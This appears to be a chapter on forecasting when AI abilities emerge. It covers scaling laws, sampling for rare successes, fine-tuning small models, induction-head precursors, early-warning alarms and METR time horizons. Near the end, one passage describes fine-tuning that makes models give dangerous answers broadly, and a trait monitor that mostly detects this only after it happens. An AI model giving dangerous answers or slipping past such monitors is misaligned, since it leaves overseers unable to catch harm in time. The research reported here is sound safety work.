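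Averaging scores can also create a false threshold. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. As models grow, their scores on the easy questions rise from 25% to 35%, while their scores on the hard ones fall from 25% to 15%. The average stays at 25% and rises only when scores on the hard questions start to improve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump persists when researchers change the scoring rule, the prompt and the subset of questions.

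So the scoring rule explains much of the abruptness in tasks with long exact answers, but probably not all of it elsewhere. Du and colleagues found their threshold of 2.2 by training models that had already crossed it, unlike the reactor builders' threshold of *k* = 1, which Fermi knew before anyone had reached it.

### Counting rare successes

The simplest way to look for an ability that seems absent is to make more attempts. If a model succeeds at rate *r*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or approximately *e*⁻ʳⁿ. This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/*r* attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is about 300 attempts for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

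To turn rare successes into a forecast, a tester would:

1. choose tasks that a program can check automatically;
2. give each task to several models of increasing size, trained by the same recipe;
3. keep sampling until even the smallest model has succeeded a reasonable number of times;
4. fit a curve to the success rates, such as OpenAI's formula, and extend it.

Suppose a small model succeeds at a task in 0.1% of attempts, and a model with ten times the computing power succeeds in 1%. OpenAI's formula then gives a success rate of 4.6% after the next tenfold increase and 13% after the one following. A tester who made only 100 attempts with each of the first two models would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes from either, and so no sign of the later improvement.

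Estimating a rate takes many more attempts than finding one success. After 3/*r* attempts the tester expects three successes but could easily see one or six. About 100/*r* attempts, or 100,000 for the small model in this example, would usually put the estimate within 20% of the true rate. Running that many is practical for a short arithmetic problem, but not for a task that takes an AI agent several hours. OpenAI also warns that larger models sometimes do worse on an individual problem, so the curve is more reliable for a group of tasks than for one.

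A related method predicts rare behaviour by the same model in wider use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to do something unwanted, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis, in response to each of many requests. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more requests. By extending this trend, they could forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A developer could use this method to anticipate what a model will do once millions of people have it, but not what the next model can do.

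### Fine-tuning small models

If a small model never succeeds at a task, repeated sampling gives forecasters no success rate to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned models on examples of a task, the ability appeared in weaker models, at a higher loss than usual. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They extrapolated from this pattern to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

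They began with copies saved during the training of a model with 3 billion weights, nearly all of which performed at or near chance on the chosen tasks. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data and tested them. To the results they fitted a curve that is flat at first and then rises in a straight line:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the model's pre-training loss, *B* is performance at chance and *A* is the slope. *E* is the loss at which the ability appears. It depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

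*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*

Here *k*, *α* and *C* are again fitted numbers, unrelated to those in OpenAI's formulas. Finally, the researchers reduced *D* to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gave the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should acquire the ability. They checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion weights and counted it as a success if it was within 0.1 of the true loss.

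It succeeded on all four tasks. By leaving out the later copies, they also measured how far ahead the method could predict.

| Task | How much more computing power the ability needed than the best model used to predict it |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
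| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

These figures can be converted roughly into time. According to Epoch AI data presented in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the computing power used to train language models has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years. At that rate, a 4.3-fold increase takes about nine months and a 1.9-fold increase takes about four. The actual times would be shorter if training methods also improved.

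All four abilities already existed in larger models, so the researchers knew that they would appear. They also tried the method on a programming test that even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, almost always failed. They predicted that the ability to pass it would most likely appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists.

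The method requires a few hundred good examples of the task, which may be hard to get if no model and few people can do it. Snell and colleagues also suspect that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many different skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the formation of a new one. This uncertainty matters less when forecasting than when testing a current model, as long as the relation between examples and loss still holds.

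### Reading along with an expert

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise parts of the solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this to build a finer-grained measure for hard tasks on which small models all score about the same. They give the model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger AI model. At each token, they compare the model's predictions with what the expert wrote, for instance by checking whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions. They then average the results, giving more weight to the more informative tokens.

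Researchers used measurements from early in a training run to predict later scores across an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of existing methods. Their measures also ranked different models better than ordinary loss did. Across 18 models and six difficult tests, the correlation between predicted and actual order averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

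However, no single measure was best for every task. For the ranking, the researchers selected and combined measures from a set of 80, using tests on which they already knew the models' scores. An observer worried about an entirely new ability would have to hope that a combination chosen on familiar tasks also worked for the new one.

### Pooling public models

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, but they can compare those that others have released. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed a method for this, which they called observational scaling laws. As Kearns describes it, they collected many models' scores on many tests and used a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to summarise each model's scores in a few numbers. They treated these numbers as measures of general capability and fitted a curve relating them to performance on a new task.

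This accounts for differences between developers. Suppose one company's models reach a general score of 5 with 10²³ training operations, and a less efficient company's models need 10²⁴. If the first company's models gain some ability at a score of 5, an observer can predict that the second company's models will gain it at that score too, and can use the second company's earlier models to estimate how much computing power that will take.

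Kearns found problems with this approach when he applied it to results from a public leaderboard. The main number it extracted was largely a stand-in for the model's size. The method also treats every test score as exact, so it fits the quirks of particular tests as well as the underlying abilities. His version, which allows for errors in the scores, better predicted results on tests it had not used.

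The public record can also mislead forecasters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training models on the tasks in a test can make their performance look more predictable, and that this confuses comparisons between older and newer models. The paper estimates the best performance that models reach at each level of computing power, rather than the average. The best performance is more useful to an observer concerned about danger, because one unusually capable model is enough to cause harm.

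| Method | What the forecaster needs | Longest successful forecast reported, in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the loss curve | Well-tuned smaller models | 10,000 times (OpenAI) |
| Extending success rates | Tasks that small models sometimes solve | 1,000 times (OpenAI) |
| Reading along with an expert | Written solutions | 18 times (Patel and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task | 4.3 times (Snell and colleagues) |

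The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models and standards of success. Even so, the longest-range forecasts were of loss and of abilities that small models already had. When nearly all the models began at chance, the best forecast reached only about four times ahead.

### How often do abilities follow a fitted curve?

A few successful forecasts don't show how often forecasting works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly along a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, performance was too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped.

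The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not the chance that someone could predict a dangerous ability. Some of the noisy results might also become regular with more data. In another set of models, for example, one reading test showed no trend, apparently because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was clearer when Lourie and colleagues looked at models with a wider range of losses.

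More worryingly, apparently minor choices can change the conclusion. One comparison covered models trained on two collections of text, using each model's loss on the same test text as a common scale. One training collection looked better for answering questions in a conversation when the test text was ordinary web text, but the other looked better when it was computer code. Performance on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one set of experiments but changed direction in another set that differed in details such as the number of answer options. A forecaster therefore has to recheck a curve whenever the set-up changes.

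### Do small experiments transfer?

Part of the trouble may come from careless small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of one with 268 million. They varied how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one clearly, but it predicted the larger model's loss poorly. With 256, its prediction was accurate.

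Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million weights, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. A hurried developer may therefore train its small models badly and its large ones well, and then mistake the difference for an unexpected gain from scale.

Long extrapolations were still unreliable after careful tuning. In these 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of small models. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor differed so much.

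In the earlier example, the three smallest runs had losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.72, which implied a floor of 2.0. If noise had lowered the last figure to 2.70, the fitted floor would have been 1.87, and the predicted loss at a million times the smallest run's computing power would have been 1.99 instead of 2.09. If some ability appears at a loss of 2.2, it would arrive at about 32,000 times the smallest run's computing power on the first curve and about 9,000 times on the second. An error of 0.02 in one measurement therefore changes the forecast computing power by a factor of 3.6, nearly as much as the longest advance notice that Snell and colleagues achieved.

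Small experiments are more dependable for comparing designs. Lourie and colleagues used them to settle a question about transformer layout that had taken researchers nearly three years to answer. This worked because models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. Du and colleagues found the same for models of different sizes. The relation no longer holds when developers change the training data, which they do often.

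### What smaller models can't show

All these methods require someone to name a task first. Wei and colleagues note that developers do not explicitly train language models for most of the tasks people give them, and that nobody knows the full range of what the models can do. Wei also notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that nobody has tested all possible tasks. Forecasters can list abilities that today's models lack, such as those measured by tests on which the models still score at chance, and track them. But for an ability nobody has listed, forecasters have no success rates to extend, no examples for fine-tuning and no expert solution to read.

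The methods also assume that the next model will be a larger version of the last. Snell and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models with a different architecture, or to models that learn by imitating other models. The most important exception to this assumption so far is reasoning training, which set o1 apart from GPT-4o even though both had the same pre-training loss.

Developers can try a new method on small models first, but the results may be misleading. In the work that Wei and colleagues reviewed, asking a model to reason step by step on mathematical word problems gave better results than ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion weights. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. Someone who had tested either technique only on small models could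 reasonably have dropped it. Other researchers soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which a technique begins to help can change.

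## Watching training for early signs of an ability

A developer who can't predict an ability from smaller models can still watch the large one as it trains, by testing the answers of saved copies and examining their internal numbers. A *precursor* is a measurable change that comes before an ability appears. If a precursor is reliable enough to serve as an alarm, the *lead time* is the time between the alarm and the ability's appearance.

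The loss curve is a poor place to look for precursors because it averages over so many predictions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add five-digit numbers, and it learned the tokens of the answer in separate bursts. Most of these appeared as bumps in the average loss, but one was invisible because the network was still improving on another token. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that a smooth loss curve hides such bursts throughout the training of language models. They found some by grouping examples whose loss changed in similar ways. This method doesn't require naming the skill beforehand, but someone still has to study each group to work out what the model has learned.

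### Grokking

Sometimes an ability appears long after training seems to have finished. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 97-hour clock, and tested them on the missing entries. In the most extreme example, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps by memorising them. It showed almost no ability to fill in the missing entries for the first 100,000 steps, and took about a million to do so almost perfectly.

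An observer who tested that network at step 50,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise. For some other operations, that conclusion would have been correct, because the networks never generalised in the time allowed. The observer could not have used test scores alone to tell the two cases apart.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, asked whether a network is making progress during such a plateau or only searching at random until it gets lucky. The network had to determine whether an odd or even number of certain secret bits in a string were 1s. With 50 bits, 3 of them secret, there are 19,600 possible trios. A guess that includes two of the three secret bits does no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't show when a network is nearly right.

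If the networks had been searching at random, a few of the million trials should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any of the network's weights since the start of training. It grew steadily while accuracy stayed near 50%, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random noise. They proved that, for a simplified network and long strings, the error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training.

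### Measuring progress inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found more specific measures by working out how a network does its sums. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations. For each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b*, it in effect calculates several waves of the form

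cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

and adds them up. Each wave is at its highest when *c* is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest total. The finished network used five values of *k*, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The researchers then measured how well each earlier copy did using only those five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training examples.

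| Epochs | Loss on new sums | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls as the network memorises |
| 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general method therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs during which the network's answers to new sums did not change. The sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers. The training algorithm constantly shrinks the weights, and the general method works with smaller weights than memorisation does.

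This history is less useful as a forecast. Calculating either measure requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which can be measured without knowing which ones, but this concentration rose sharply only in the last phase. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. They had no equivalent of the reactor builders' inverse count, which pointed to a threshold known in advance.

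Such long delays may also be unusual in language models. They occurred when the network trained repeatedly on the same limited set of examples. With enough data, performance on the training examples and on new ones improved together, though often still abruptly.

### How a model learns to continue a repeated sequence

The best-studied ability that language models gain abruptly is using a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, a model with this ability predicts that "Dursley" will come next.

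A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together:

1. A *previous-token head* attaches to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
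2. When "Mrs" appears again, an *induction head* looks for a token that carries the record "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and makes it a more likely prediction.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in the training data. They also cause some new mistakes. When Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter book, models that had just gained induction heads were worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because they predicted another "Dursley".

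In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' use of context improved in the same window. Before the window, the loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards, the difference stayed at about 0.4. One-layer models showed this jump only when the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from context. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is mostly that the two changes happen together.

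The ability appears abruptly partly because it needs two heads. Nanda and colleagues suggest that while both heads are rough, improving either one barely reduces the loss, so training changes them slowly. As one improves, the other becomes more useful, and both then improve faster. If the previous-token head tends to form first, an observer could treat it as an early sign of the ability.

The precursor has to be a function rather than a particular component. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active weights each and found induction heads within the first 0.3–2% of training. But the early set of induction heads overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some early heads stopped performing the function and others began to, so a monitor that tracked a single head could lose the signal while the ability remained.

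### A forecast with a lead time

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tested whether the previous-token head could predict when the ability to continue repeated sequences would appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting weights. Howe counted the ability as present when a model's loss was at least 2 lower on repeated text than on unfamiliar text in two tests in a row. A difference of 2 means the model gives the right token roughly seven times the probability on repeated text. The alarm went off when a first-layer score for attention to the previous token reached 0.10.

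The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to gain the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means the same order.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same rank correlation, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. It was detecting the ability as it arrived, which the correlation alone would not have shown.

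To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not gain the ability. Ten trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm.

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. The rule was that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This forecast was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

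### An alarm that failed, and its repair

In the first language, a model could predict most tokens from the current token alone, so attending to the previous token was useful only for continuing repetitions. Howe suspected that this made the test too easy and designed a second language in which the next token also depended on the previous token. In that language, previous-token heads were useful to a model whether or not it ever formed induction heads.

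Howe trained ten models on this language under conditions that blocked the ability, and the precursor raised a false alarm in all ten. This made it useless for this language, though it had raised no false alarms in another that differed in a single respect.

The solution was to require a second sign at the same test, a slight early improvement in copying repeated text. This sign was also unreliable by itself, and in the first language it had not predicted when the ability would appear. But the combined rule, which Howe had written down before the experiment, gave no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In the second language, its median lead time was 1,900 steps, and the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which ten models gained the ability.

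| Alarm | Median lead time | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, first language | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token head, second language | – | 10 of 10 |
| Combined rule, second language | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

The combined rule makes sense given how the mechanism works. A previous-token head is one necessary part, and the slight improvement in copying suggests that the model is beginning to use it for copying. Someone who didn't know the mechanism would have had little reason to combine these two signs in particular.

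### From an alarm to a date

The fixed forecast of about 975 steps was also unreliable when the training settings changed. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the ability's appearance grew 2.27 times. Halving the number of examples per step had nearly the same effect.

The ratio was steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability, so the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the alarm step:

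predicted step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a fresh test. Before training five models at a new learning rate, Howe predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did in all five.

Suppose the alarm comes at step 5,000. The ability should then appear near step 5,950, and probably between steps 5,550 and 6,800, so the observer has about 950 steps to act and should plan for as few as 550. Infrequent testing shortens this warning. If the precursor crosses its threshold at step 5,000 but the developer doesn't check until step 5,500, only about 450 steps remain. With checks every 2,000 steps, at 4,000 and 6,000, the alarm would probably come after the ability appears. When a check comes late, the observer should multiply the estimated crossing step by 1.19, rather than the step of the check. Using step 5,500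 would put the ability at step 6,545, almost 600 steps too late.

If the warning time is proportional to how long an ability takes to appear, abilities that appear early come with little notice. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, an ability that appeared on day 2, around when Xu's results suggest induction heads would have formed, would come with about eight hours' notice. One that appeared on day 60 would come with more than nine days' notice, if the same ratio applied. Nobody yet knows whether the ratio of 1.19 applies to other abilities, or why it has that value.

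### Random timing

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), published a month before Howe's study, could be read as ruling out such forecasts. It examined the public Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights.

In one task, a model was given the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to produce the final 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the others learned it at widely varying points in training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the abruptness.

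The researchers then took the first saved copy that could do the task and recorded which parts of the input its attention heads focused on. They made 16 heads in the preceding copy, usually saved 1,000 training steps earlier, focus on the same parts. The earlier copy then showed most of the ability, so most of what else it needed must already have been in place. Similarly, Park and colleagues' image generator could combine size and colour before ordinary requests revealed it. This method can't forecast an ability by itself, because an observer needs the later copy to know where the heads should focus, but it does suggest what to watch during training.

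A change in design could also upset a forecast. On artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that longer inputs made the right pattern of attention much harder to learn. In the hardest version of one task, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers guided attention towards the right places from the start, the models learned almost at once. A developer who found a better way to guide attention might therefore see an ability appear much earlier than expected from previous runs.

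Other experiments confirm that chance affects how well a model performs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised. At many model sizes, models that differed only in their random seed split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The paper shows that a researcher could make progress across sizes look either smooth or abrupt by choosing which seeds to plot.

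Because the timing is random, nobody can tell from the settings alone when a particular run will gain the ability, but the run itself provides more information once training is under way. Before training, someone who knew Howe's results could say only that a new run of the same kind would probably gain the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. After the alarm, the forecast range was 300 steps wide. A run with an unlucky start formed both the precursor and the ability late.

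Barak and colleagues' results help explain why this is possible. When they trained networks several times from the same starting weights on different random examples, the networks succeeded at similar times. Different starting weights led to very different times. In that task, then, much of the variation in timing was determined before training began, though nobody could predict when a network would succeed from its starting weights.

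Developers can also combine the two kinds of forecast. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified setting, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. A developer could use a relation like this to estimate a rough date, then revise it when the precursor appears.

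Howe's runs varied much less than the Pythia models did, with the slowest taking only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Predicting whether an ability will appear is also harder than predicting when. The small Pythia models that failed through bad luck would be a more realistic test than models whose designer deliberately blocked the ability. If the unlucky models formed the precursor and then stalled, they would produce false alarms.

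### How to test an early-warning method fairly

It is easy to find some internal number that changed before an ability appeared, especially in hindsight. Howe's procedure makes it much harder to mistake such a coincidence for a warning. In outline, a researcher should:

1. define the ability by a fixed score, before looking at the results;
2. train some models that gain the ability and others that cannot, including some that have another reason to form the precursor;
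3. choose the alarm threshold on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in no more than, say, 5% of blocked runs;
4. write down the complete rule, including the forecast range, and stop changing it;
5. apply it once to new runs, some of them with different settings;
6. report the lead time, false alarms, missed events and accuracy of the forecast range together, alongside the same figures for a simple alarm based on loss.

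Each step guards against a mistake that is easy to make. Howe first defined the ability as reaching half of a run's own best score. In one public model, a single unusually high score late in training raised that threshold and changed when the ability seemed to appear, which would not happen with a fixed threshold.

An alarm can also fail when the training method changes. In experiments on grokking, an alarm that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe altered the training method, the lead fell to zero because the signals that had suppressed false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A fresh test showed that another measure, which had seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, was responding largely to the experimenter's own changes to training.

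Howe reports no false alarms from the properly designed alarm in 33 blocked runs, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm. That many runs are affordable with two-layer models, which Howe trained on one consumer graphics card, but not with models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

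### What stands between these results and the largest models

Some evidence from larger models suggests that the precursor comes first. Howe checked public copies of seven models from three families, the largest with about a billion weights. In one model, the previous-token head was present after a billion tokens of training, when the ability was still absent. But the five Pythia models all gained the ability at about the same point, and each had only one run, so they couldn't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

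The most encouraging result from still larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, is about detection rather than prediction. Fine-tuning such models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make them give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for this by tracking seven internal measures of traits such as honesty and power-seeking every ten training steps. On types of training data they had not used to set up the alarm, it missed 1.8% of dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

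Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, however, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same check in 16 and afterwards in four, so its median lead time was zero. Like Howe's loss alarm, it mostly detected changes that had already happened, but it could still save money by helping a developer decide when to run expensive tests of behaviour.

Detecting an ability early requires knowing which mechanisms to watch for, as well as having better instruments. Howe could watch for a previous-token head because researchers had spent years working out how models continue repeated sequences. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model breaks into a well-defended network. That ability probably depends on many mechanisms, some of which also help with harmless programming, so they could form whether or not the model is learning to attack networks. Howe's single precursor failed ten times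 out of ten in that situation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list predicting when a model will learn specific abilities among the field's goals, and say that the field still has considerable progress to make on most of them.

Nanda and colleagues suggest two ways forward if large models remain too complicated to understand fully. Researchers could work out a mechanism in small models and look for parts of it in large ones, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. Or they could search for measures that indicate progress on any task. The second approach would be far more valuable to an observer worried about an ability nobody has named, but its impressive results are also more likely to be coincidences.

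A developer of a leading model usually has one full-size run and no blocked copies to compare it with. Before that run begins, the developer could train small models that are blocked from learning a few dangerous abilities, for example by removing the data an ability depends on, and reject any alarm that still goes off in them. But many dangerous abilities may not appear in small models even without the block. The developer then couldn't use small runs to check that an alarm goes off when it should, so its staying off in the blocked models would show nothing.

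## Checking the methods against the jumps of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can't inspect the training records of the leading commercial models to check whether an internal alarm would have worked, but they can check whether people who followed public results expected the large gains of 2025 and 2026.

### A rule for judging a case

Almost any impressive model can look like a jump afterwards. A fairer way to judge is to find a trend or forecast that somebody stated before the release, compare it with the result on the same measure, and convert the difference into months of ordinary progress. If the measure normally doubles every *d* months, and the result is *R* when the prediction was *P*, then:

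months ahead = *d* × log₂(*R*/*P*)

For example, if a measure doubles every six months and a model scores 20 when the trend predicted 10, the model is six months ahead. If a measure rises by a steady number of points each month, dividing the model's surplus points by the monthly rise gives its lead in months. AI Impacts does much the same for older technologies but counts in years. Months suit AI better because leading developers release new models every few months.

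Forecasts of jumps that never came are also evidence of how well the methods work. Someone who examines only the releases that made headlines will conclude that jumps are common and that nobody ever raises a false alarm.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The most widely followed trend is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

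Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. It timed engineers on them, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it could not get valid human times, so an expert's figure had to serve instead. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

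*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The fitted numbers are the time horizon *h*, which is the task length at which the chance is 50%, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6.

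| Time the task takes a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A manager who relied on the 12-hour figure and gave the model jobs that take half a working day would see about a third of them fail.

### A trend that sped up

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every 196 days, which METR (2026) rounds to seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

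Extending the March 2025 trend for 20 months gives a horizon of about 9 hours. By the rule above, a horizon of 27 hours is more than ten months ahead of that trend, and the lead might have been larger if METR had kept the easier tasks.

This happened over several releases, however, rather than in a single leap. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put that year's doubling time at around 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Extrapolating at that rate from one hour in March 2025 would have given about 23 hours for November 2026, only a month behind the result. A forecast based on the long-run trend would have fallen further behind with each release.

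Greenblatt's essay also describes a possible jump that did not happen. He had seen reasonably good arguments that developers' much larger investment in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. The best measured model had a horizon of about five hours in January 2026, and a new model passed eight hours in February, about six months after the August date.

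How far the speed-up extends beyond software is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check automatically, because they are less suited to reinforcement learning. An observer worried about laboratory biology, for example, would need to track AI progress in that field separately.

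Work inside companies also looks different from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam's central estimate is about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google's.

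Part of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation, which converts scores on another index into hours. With the *β* in the earlier example, even a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of less than 3 hours. But OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also suggests a 50% horizon far below 27 hours. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is close to a 50% horizon of a few hours.

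METR's critics disagree more about how long the time horizons are than about how fast they are growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

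Measuring the past rate accurately is not enough to predict the future either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 analysis by the statistician Jonas Moss, fits four reasonable curves to METR's results. All four match the past data equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Was Claude Opus 4.6 a jump?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The long-run trend would have predicted about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, so the model was between five and six months ahead of the trend.

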